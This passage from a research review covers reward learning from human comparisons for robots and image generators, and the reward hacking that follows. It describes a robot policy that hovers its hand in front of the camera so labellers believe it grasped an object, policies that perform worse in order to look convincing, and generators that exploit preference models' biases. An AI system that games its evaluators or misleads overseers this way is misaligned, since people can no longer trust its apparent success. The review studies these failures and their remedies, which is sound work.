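Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. When the hand covers the object, the labeller thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand has grasped it, so hovering has an apparent reward of 0.8. A real attempt succeeds half the time. A success looks just like hovering and a failure is obvious, so a real attempt has an average apparent reward of 0.4, half of 0.8. The policy therefore learns to hover. With depth lines, hovering has an apparent reward of 0 and a real attempt 0.5, so the policy learns to grasp.

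The paper also proves that some policies will perform worse at the task to make a good impression, a behaviour it calls overjustification. A robot might learn to hold every object up to the camera before putting it away, because labellers trust a grasp they can see clearly. Telling labellers about a known trick would make them less ready to believe in the grasp, but they can't allow for tricks nobody has noticed.

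### What a video leaves out

Video shows a movement but leaves out much of what produces it. Labellers couldn't see torque in the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, so the tasks had no torque penalty, and nothing in the labels discouraged a policy from straining its motors.

The reward model receives the torques, which the labellers can't see, so it can connect them with the labellers' choices by accident. If the steadiest-looking clips happened to come from motors working hard against each other, the model could learn to reward strain. Something like this happened in Reacher, where the true reward penalised large torques but the learned reward almost always favoured torque at one of the two joints.

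After their drone experiments, Merk and colleagues warned that labellers can judge a flight's shape and smoothness but can't directly perceive thrust, turning rates or energy use. A policy might therefore look impressive but fly badly by engineering standards. They also warned that the camera angle and rendering affect how good a manoeuvre looks.

The camera angle could change what the drone learns. If a distant camera is 30 degrees to one side of a head-on view, the loop's width appears shrunk to 87% (the cosine of 30 degrees) while its height is unchanged. A perfectly round loop then looks narrow, and one that is 15% wider than it is tall looks round. Labellers who want a round loop would consistently choose the wide one, and anyone watching from the front would see the fault. Moving the camera to the front fixes the width but makes it harder to see the drone drifting towards or away from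 the viewer.

### Whether a labeller can be wrong about looks

When the goal is appearance, a hidden fault doesn't mislead the labeller if the view on their screen is the only one that matters. For example, an animated figure in a film shot can have an arm passing through its back, provided the camera never shows it. The audience will see the same shot that the labeller found beautiful.

Labellers usually assume things that a clip doesn't show. Someone who admires a robot's landing may assume that the robot is in control and isn't damaging its knees. Someone choosing a dance for a stage may assume that it looks as good from the side seats. One way to test whether a preference depends on such an assumption is to supply the missing fact and ask again. If the labeller still prefers the landing after learning that the motors were close to failure, the preference was about looks. If the choice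 changes, the original choice depended on something the clip didn't show.

The designer can also be mistaken. Labellers told to judge only looks haven't been misled about safety, because nobody asked them about it. A designer who then puts the policy on a real robot is wrong to assume that a graceful movement is safe.

### Several views, displayed measurements and written limits

The most direct way to address a misleading camera angle is to show labellers more than one view. People who evaluate generated images and video already do this. For *MVReward* (2024), annotators ranked generated objects shown from several sides, which produced 16,000 comparisons for a reward model. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), evaluators see two synchronised views from each of two systems, compare the systems on one quality at a time, and can answer "Cannot Judge". Neither project shows whether extra views stop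 a robot from learning a trick like the gripper's.

Two views also give the labeller twice as much to watch. A quicker option is to show one view and change the camera position at random between comparisons. If hovering hides the gap from only one position in ten, its average apparent reward falls from 0.8 to about 0.08, well below that of a real attempt. This works because the reward model scores the robot's state, which doesn't depend on the camera position. However, no camera angle would show torque or energy.

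Merk and colleagues suggest displaying a measurement beside the clip, such as a bar for energy use. This is most useful when labellers need to decide how much extra energy a more graceful movement is worth. But they may start choosing the clip with the shorter bar and stop looking at the movement. If everyone simply wants lower energy use, a designer can put the simulator's measurement of it directly in the reward without asking labellers.

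Asking about each criterion separately can keep the measurement from dominating. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), labellers compare two robot videos on several criteria, and for open-ended tasks they name the criteria themselves. As a robot got better at folding shorts, the labellers shifted their attention from the rough quality of the fold to wrinkles and alignment. *MAPL*, the walking-robot method that uses a language model as its labeller, fits a separate reward to each criterion and adds the rewards up. Separate questions make it clearer what a label refers to, but they can't distinguish grace from slowness if the two always occur together, because both questions then get the same answers.

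For safety, a written limit is better than either a label or a bar. A large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh an ordinary penalty. If the model overrates a violent landing by 2 and the penalty for excessive force is 1, the policy still gains by landing violently. *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, instead cuts off future reward with some probability when the robot breaks a rule. For collisions of the body or knees and for excessive force on the feet, that probability can reach 1. For softer rules, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the policy can explore. The method also has hand-written style rules, but applies them only on flat ground because good ones are hard to define elsewhere.

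If a designer combines such limits with a reward that is learned from comparisons and averages zero, many steps have negative rewards, and a policy could gain by breaking a rule on purpose, just as a robot could by falling early. The designer would first have to raise the reward until it is positive on ordinary steps. A limit also covers only what someone thought to measure. In a simulator, a rule that the object must leave the table would have exposed the hovering hand at once, but someone would have had to write that rule before seeing the trick.

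## Learned taste in images and video

Generated pictures should be the most favourable case for learning a reward for taste, because a labeller who compares two of them sees exactly what the audience will see. A video of a robot, by contrast, doesn't show motor strain and can hide a gap behind the robot's hand. The labeller's choice also applies to the whole picture, so the reward model can give the picture one score instead of dividing the judgment among many steps.

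People usually ask an image generator for something in words, so the reward model takes the text prompt as a second input. A fine painting of a horse should score badly if the prompt was for a bicycle. Researchers also build the reward model from a network already trained on a very large number of pictures, rather than training one from scratch, and use the comparisons to adjust it.

### From caption matching to preference

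The usual starting point in 2023 was CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with their captions. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers `f`, the other turns the text into a list `g` of the same length, and the score measures how well the lists line up:

`score = f1*g1 + f2*g2 + ... + fn*gn`

CLIP measures whether a picture fits a text, not whether people like it. To model preferences, researchers train such networks on people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt. PickScore, HPSv2 (the second Human Preference Score) and ImageReward all date from 2023. The first two adapt CLIP this way, while ImageReward starts from a similar model, BLIP. Two successors from 2025, UnifiedReward and HPSv3, start from vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input.

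Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, compared these models on four sets of human choices. They also tested their own model, DiNa-LRM, which they built on an image generator and fitted to about 800,000 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the chosen picture higher:

| Model | ImageReward test set | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
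| ImageReward | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 |
| HPSv2 | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.8 | 83.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
| DiNa-LRM | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 |

HPSv3 has the highest average, but much of its lead comes from HPDv3, its companion dataset, which also supplied DiNa-LRM's training data. On GenAI-Bench, the best newer model beats PickScore by only 2.4 points.

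Disagreement between people limits how high these figures can go. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement between annotators of 65.7% on the ImageReward test set and 59.7% on HPDv2. If two people agree on 59.7% of pairs, a model that doesn't know who is choosing can predict one person's choice at most about 72% of the time. Several models exceed 80% on HPDv2, so its test labels presumably combine several people's votes. A model can therefore predict the majority's choice well but still often be wrong about an individual viewer's choice.

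### Scoring unfinished pictures, and video

DiNa-LRM learns from pictures with random noise added, because the generator it is built on spent its own training removing noise. Noise makes a comparison less certain, and Liu and colleagues put this into the formula. With `t` running from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, and `Phi` the area under a bell curve as before, the probability of choosing A is:

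`P(A over B) = Phi((R(A) - R(B)) / sqrt(4*t^2 + 0.02))`

When two pictures' scores differ by 0.2, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one is 0.92 for clean pictures, 0.60 at `t` = 0.4 and 0.55 at `t` = 0.8. The uncertainty in this formula is set in advance by the amount of noise, whereas the drone researchers' Gaussian formula took it from disagreement between networks. Setting it by noise level raised average accuracy to 71.5%, from 70.7% with a constant uncertainty.

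Many generators work on a compressed code and turn it into pixels only at the end. DiNa-LRM scores the code directly, and training a generator with it took about half the peak memory that HPSv3 needed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may give too little weight to faults visible only in the pixels.

Reward models for video follow the same pattern as those for images. VideoScore (2024) adds a scoring layer to a vision-language model, and VR-Thinker (2025) generates a chain of reasoning before the score. Liu and colleagues write that a video score must also cover consistency over time, whether a person or object keeps its identity, and physical plausibility. They expect that extending their own model to video would take new preference data. A single score for a clip doesn't show which of these a viewer disliked. A model trained only on still images can't have learned anything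 about rhythm. The experiments on drift described below all used still images.

### Aesthetic predictors

An aesthetic predictor is trained to predict the ratings people gave to single pictures, rather than their choices between two. The widely used Aesthetic Score is a small network that takes CLIP's embedding of a picture as input.

The predictor has the usual drawbacks of ratings, but a bigger problem for training is that it doesn't receive the prompt. If the prompt is for a bicycle and the generator makes a beautiful horse, the image scores as high as it would if the prompt had been for a horse. Training on this score alone therefore doesn't reward the generator for following the prompt.

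### How a generator trains against a score

Most of the generators in these experiments start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, as the movement generator MDM does. There are two main ways to train one against a reward model. The first is reinforcement learning, usually with a method called GRPO:

- The generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, each from different noise.
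- The reward model scores every picture.
- A program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
- It then adjusts the generator so that the choices behind above-average pictures become more likely, and those behind below-average ones less likely.

Liu and colleagues used 576 pictures for each update, 18 for each of 32 prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates a similar size, but it also magnifies trivial differences. If four pictures score 0.290, 0.291, 0.292 and 0.295, the best one is 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and it would still be 1.6 above if the gaps were ten times as wide. When a group's pictures are equally good, the generator still learns from whatever minor feature separates their scores.

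The second way is to pass gradients through the reward model. Because the reward model is a neural network, a program can calculate how a small change to each part of the picture would alter the score, and how a small change to each of the generator's weights would alter the picture. It then moves the weights in the direction that raises the score. Doing this through every denoising step takes too much memory and can make training unstable. A method called ReFL therefore predicts the finished picture in a single jump, as in the MotionCritic experiment, and traces the gradient only through that jump. In Liu and colleagues' version, the jump came somewhere in the last quarter of 40 steps. DRaFT instead traces the gradient through the last few steps.

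This shortcut of training on late steps mostly changes a picture's texture and colour, because the early steps settle its layout. Shen and colleagues tested the effect by training with PickScore as the reward on only the earliest, noisiest quarter of the process, only the last, cleanest quarter, or all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked which of the three results was most overprocessed or lacking in detail. They marked the results of late-step training significantly more often.

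### Scores that rose while people's ratings fell

Shen and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence of drift, because they asked people. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2.1 with three existing methods, two based on gradients and one, DanceGRPO, on reinforcement learning. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, which covered 500 prompts, with five annotators for each. They rated each picture as excellent, good, pass or fail. The last two columns give the percentage rated excellent:

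| Training | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

All three methods raised the reward but lowered the share of pictures that people rated excellent overall. The falls were small in absolute terms, at most about three percentage points, because few pictures were rated excellent to begin with. But people's ratings show no sign of the improvement that the higher reward suggests.

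PickScore and ImageReward rose too, although neither was used in training. A team that used them as an independent check would have concluded that the pictures had improved. Their scores probably rose because the models share some biases. Shen and colleagues report that popular reward models tend to favour smooth pictures with little detail. Each also has its own bias, with HPSv2 favouring reddish tones, PickScore purple and ImageReward overexposed areas.

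Other preference models do sometimes detect a problem. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to raise only its CLIP score. By step 400, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP, a newer preference model, by 4.4%. Almost all of that fall came after step 200. CLIP was never fitted to people's preferences, so it makes sense that the preference models' scores fell as the CLIP score rose. Preference models are much less useful for checking one another. Only new human judgments can show whether quality fell, and in the FLUX experiment those judgments contradicted every preference model in the table.

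The FLUX ratings don't clearly support the common suspicion that gradient methods, which have direct access to the reward's gradient, exploit the reward more readily than reinforcement learning does. DanceGRPO, which uses reinforcement learning, did better overall than one gradient method, ReFL, but worse than another, DRaFT. DanceGRPO used 480 hours of processor time, compared with 16 for ReFL.

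### Extra limbs, uninvited people and a slide towards animation

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues studied the kinds of faults that different rewards produce. They trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS, the object detector GDino, a model called ORM that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPS and GDino together.

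Each reward changed the images in a recognisable way. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and the other measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. GDino and ORM produced plain scenes with the object in the middle, where a detector can easily recognise it. All four rewards produced some pictures with errors, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

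To find out why training didn't remove these artefacts, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one flawed picture for the same prompt, and checked which one each model scored higher:

| Model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
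| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

Random guessing would usually score the clean picture higher in 87 to 115 of the pairs. HPS falls within that range, so it practically fails to detect the flaws. Aesthetic Score falls below it, so it tended to score the flawed picture higher. The object detector and ORM mostly gave both pictures the same score, because a racket with a bent frame is still recognisable as a racket.

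This explains why the artefacts survive training, but it is weaker evidence that training causes them. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge realism before and after training with HPS. Its ratings rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for pictures from the smaller Janus-Pro, but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for those from the larger version. This difference may arise because a weak generator has more to gain from even a poor reward. No people rated the trained generators' pictures in this study, so it can't settle whether training causes the artefacts.

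Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning, with DiNa-LRM as the reward model. The reward and PickScore rose together early in training, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned any, and it drifted towards an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt asked for realism. The researchers noticed that the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher.

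People the prompt didn't ask for may have been rewarded because they often accompanied what labellers preferred, as slowness did in the graceful walks. Liu and colleagues illustrate both patterns with selected examples and don't say how often they occurred. The shift towards animation is harder to classify as a fault, because an illustration is a legitimate response when the prompt leaves the style open. A viewer who saw one picture might be happy with it, and the problem appears only across many pictures, when nearly all of them look alike.

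### How one taste crowds out the others

Training on pooled choices directly causes some narrowing of a generator's output. Suppose a generator answers the prompt "a lighthouse" with a photograph half the time and an illustration half the time, and 60% of labellers prefer the illustration. The fitted reward gap is 0.41, as with the bouncy and calm walks, and training on that reward alone leaves the generator producing only illustrations.

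A KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving away from its original distribution, limits this. If training reaches the best possible balance between the reward `r` and a penalty with weight `beta`, the new probability of each picture is proportional to:

`original probability * exp(r / beta)`

The table shows what this does to the lighthouses:

| Weight of the penalty (`beta`) | Illustrations | Photographs |
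|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

With a weight of 1, the generator reproduces the split in people's taste, but with a weight of 0.1, the minority's style almost disappears. Each picture is still one that the original generator could have made, so a reviewer who looked at the pictures one at a time would see nothing wrong.

There is some evidence that real generators narrow in this way. Hong and colleagues saw less diversity in pictures from the generators trained with GDino or ORM, and they note that DRaFT's developers had also reported a loss of diversity and visual patterns specific to each reward. The slide towards animation is another example. This evidence comes mostly from looking at pictures. To measure the narrowing directly, researchers could generate many pictures before and after training, from prompts that leave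 the style open, and have people count the styles.

The training data can also limit what a reward model can recognise. Shen and colleagues used HPSv2.1 to steer FLUX towards named styles and found that the results depended on how common the style was in the data. "Painting", the most frequent style word, worked best. "Cyberpunk" was rarer, and training towards it produced grid-like artefacts and little overall improvement in people's ratings.

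### Adding more rewards

Hong and colleagues found that combining rewards only partly cancelled out their individual biases. Training on HPS and GDino together was steadier than training on either alone, and with the larger Janus-Pro it raised the realism score from GPT-4o to 0.57, slightly above the untrained generator's. But the pictures were still oversaturated and still had artefacts, because neither reward penalises either flaw much.

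Ba and colleagues blame part of the problem on treating all prompts alike. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others. A plain white mug may never score as high as a carnival, however well the generator draws it. The usual training goal is to minimise:

`C - (weighted sum of the rewards)`

Here `C` is one target for every prompt, and its value has no effect in this formula because a constant doesn't change the slope. Training therefore keeps pushing the score up even when the mug is as good as a plain mug can be, and from then on the score can rise only by exploiting the reward. MotionCritic caps the score at a single level to deal with this. Ba and colleagues instead set targets for each prompt. They generate 50 pictures in advance, keep those that no other picture beats on every reward, and train the generator to bring the scores of its weaker pictures closer to the scores of the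 ones they kept. GPT-4o also checks for signs of exploitation during training, and the program removes any reward that seems to cause it. This left two of the original four rewards.

Ten annotators preferred the new method's results to those of the untrained generator 76% of the time, to those from training on the HP model alone 61% of the time, and to those from training on a weighted sum of all four rewards 80% of the time. The weighted sum therefore did worst of the three alternatives, and apparently no better than no training at all. Adding poor rewards to good ones may have worked less well than using one good reward. These differences are uncertain, though. The study used 300 prompts, but all seven reported win rates match whole numbers of wins out of 93. If each rate is based on 93 comparisons, the 61% could be anything from about 51% to 71%.

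Another option is a reward for the specific fault. Hong and colleagues asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained artefacts and used its probabilities for the two answers:

`artefact reward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))`

They improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. The resulting score was higher for the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism from 0.47 to 0.66 and lowered its aesthetic score from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. This was the largest improvement in realism from any of their additions, but again only GPT-4o judged it. The new reward was higher for the flawed picture in 39 pairs, so a generator could learn to produce the artefacts that the reward misses.

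### Scoring a picture against something worse

Shen and colleagues took another approach, which was to subtract the bias. They score the same picture twice, once with words for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one, and use the difference as the reward. The table shows how this could work, with invented scores for two portraits:

| Portrait | Score as "realistic photo" | Score as "CG render" | Difference |
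|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Natural | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The glossy portrait has the higher ordinary score. But the gloss raises both of its scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the advantage, and the natural portrait ranks higher.

This method (SRPO), combined with a way to train on early denoising steps, raised the share of pictures rated excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9%, and the share rated excellent overall from 5.3% to 29.4%. Training on the early steps without the subtraction gave only 3.9% overall, so most of the improvement came from the subtraction. The ordinary HPSv2.1 score stayed at its pre-training value of 0.289, so it did not reflect the largest improvement in the study.

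The result is less general than it appears, because the researchers aimed the training at realism and detail, which were among the qualities the annotators rated. A person chose the direction in words, and the reward model only had to detect it. The method needs a pair of phrases to subtract, so it would not work for a quality that nobody can name.

An aesthetic predictor takes no prompt, so Shen and colleagues suggest altering the image instead. They add a little noise, score the clean and noisy versions, and train on the difference between the scores. A bias toward purple should cancel out, since both versions are equally purple, but the effect of fine detail on the score should remain. They report that this reduces reward hacking, but their evidence is a set of example images.

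### Staying near the original pictures

The remaining remedies keep the generator close to its original behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty, tighter limits on the size of updates, and mixing in the generator's original training loss only delayed the appearance of unrequested people and the drift towards animation. They give no figures for the delay.

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Han, Liao and colleagues argue that leaving the pretrained generator's original distribution is a root cause of reward hacking. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels is meaningless static, and the pictures a pretrained generator makes occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all arrangements. Training should move the generator along this surface toward the pictures people prefer, but nothing in a typical update keeps it there. Han and colleagues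 prove that if the direction of an update points even slightly away from the surface, a small enough step in that direction will take the picture off it.

They studied FlowDPO, which trains the generator directly on pairs of pictures without a reward model. Let `Dw` be the change since the start of training in the generator's error on the preferred picture, and `Dl` the change in its error on the rejected one. The loss is:

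`loss = ln(1 + exp(beta * (Dw - Dl)))`

With `beta` at 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the generator's error rises by 1 on the preferred picture and by 3 on the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.13, so training favors this change even though the generator got worse at both. Han and colleagues' remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term inside the logarithm that grows with the error on the preferred picture, so that getting worse at both no longer lowers the loss.

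In a test on an artificial curved surface, FlowDPO at its strongest setting put 92% of its points in the preferred region, but none of them were on the surface. Adding a KL penalty kept 87% on the surface but put only 52% in the preferred region. Mixing in the original training loss on preferred examples put 92% in the preferred region and kept 88% on the surface. ThermoDPO put 93% in the preferred region and kept 92% on the surface.

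The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs that differed in how accurately the picture reproduced written text. GenEval measures whether the picture contains the requested objects:

| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| FlowDPO with original loss on preferred pictures | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 |
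| Original loss on preferred pictures only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

Both standard remedies recovered nearly all the quality that FlowDPO had lost, as measured by HPSv3. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe the pictures from both as noticeably degraded, another case in which a preference score did not reflect visible flaws. In a human comparison on 30 prompts, ThermoDPO generally won on visual quality. Training only on the preferred pictures gave the best quality scores but improved the text much less.

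The evidence supports a narrower claim than that of a root cause. The proof gives a condition under which a generator leaves the surface but doesn't show how often real training meets it. On real pictures, the researchers inferred the departure from lower quality rather than measuring it. The training pairs also concerned spelling, not taste. Han and colleagues expect departures to be harder to notice with a reward such as PickScore, which scores the picture as a whole.

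Their account fits bent rackets and merged bodies better than it fits the drift in style. The original generator could already make a picture of an anime lighthouse, or of a stranger standing beside it. Training only made such pictures more common, so a method that just keeps every picture on the surface would allow the change. A KL penalty does resist it, because it penalizes shifts in the proportions of existing kinds of picture as well as the appearance of new kinds, but the lighthouse example shows that the penalty gives little protection when its weight is small.
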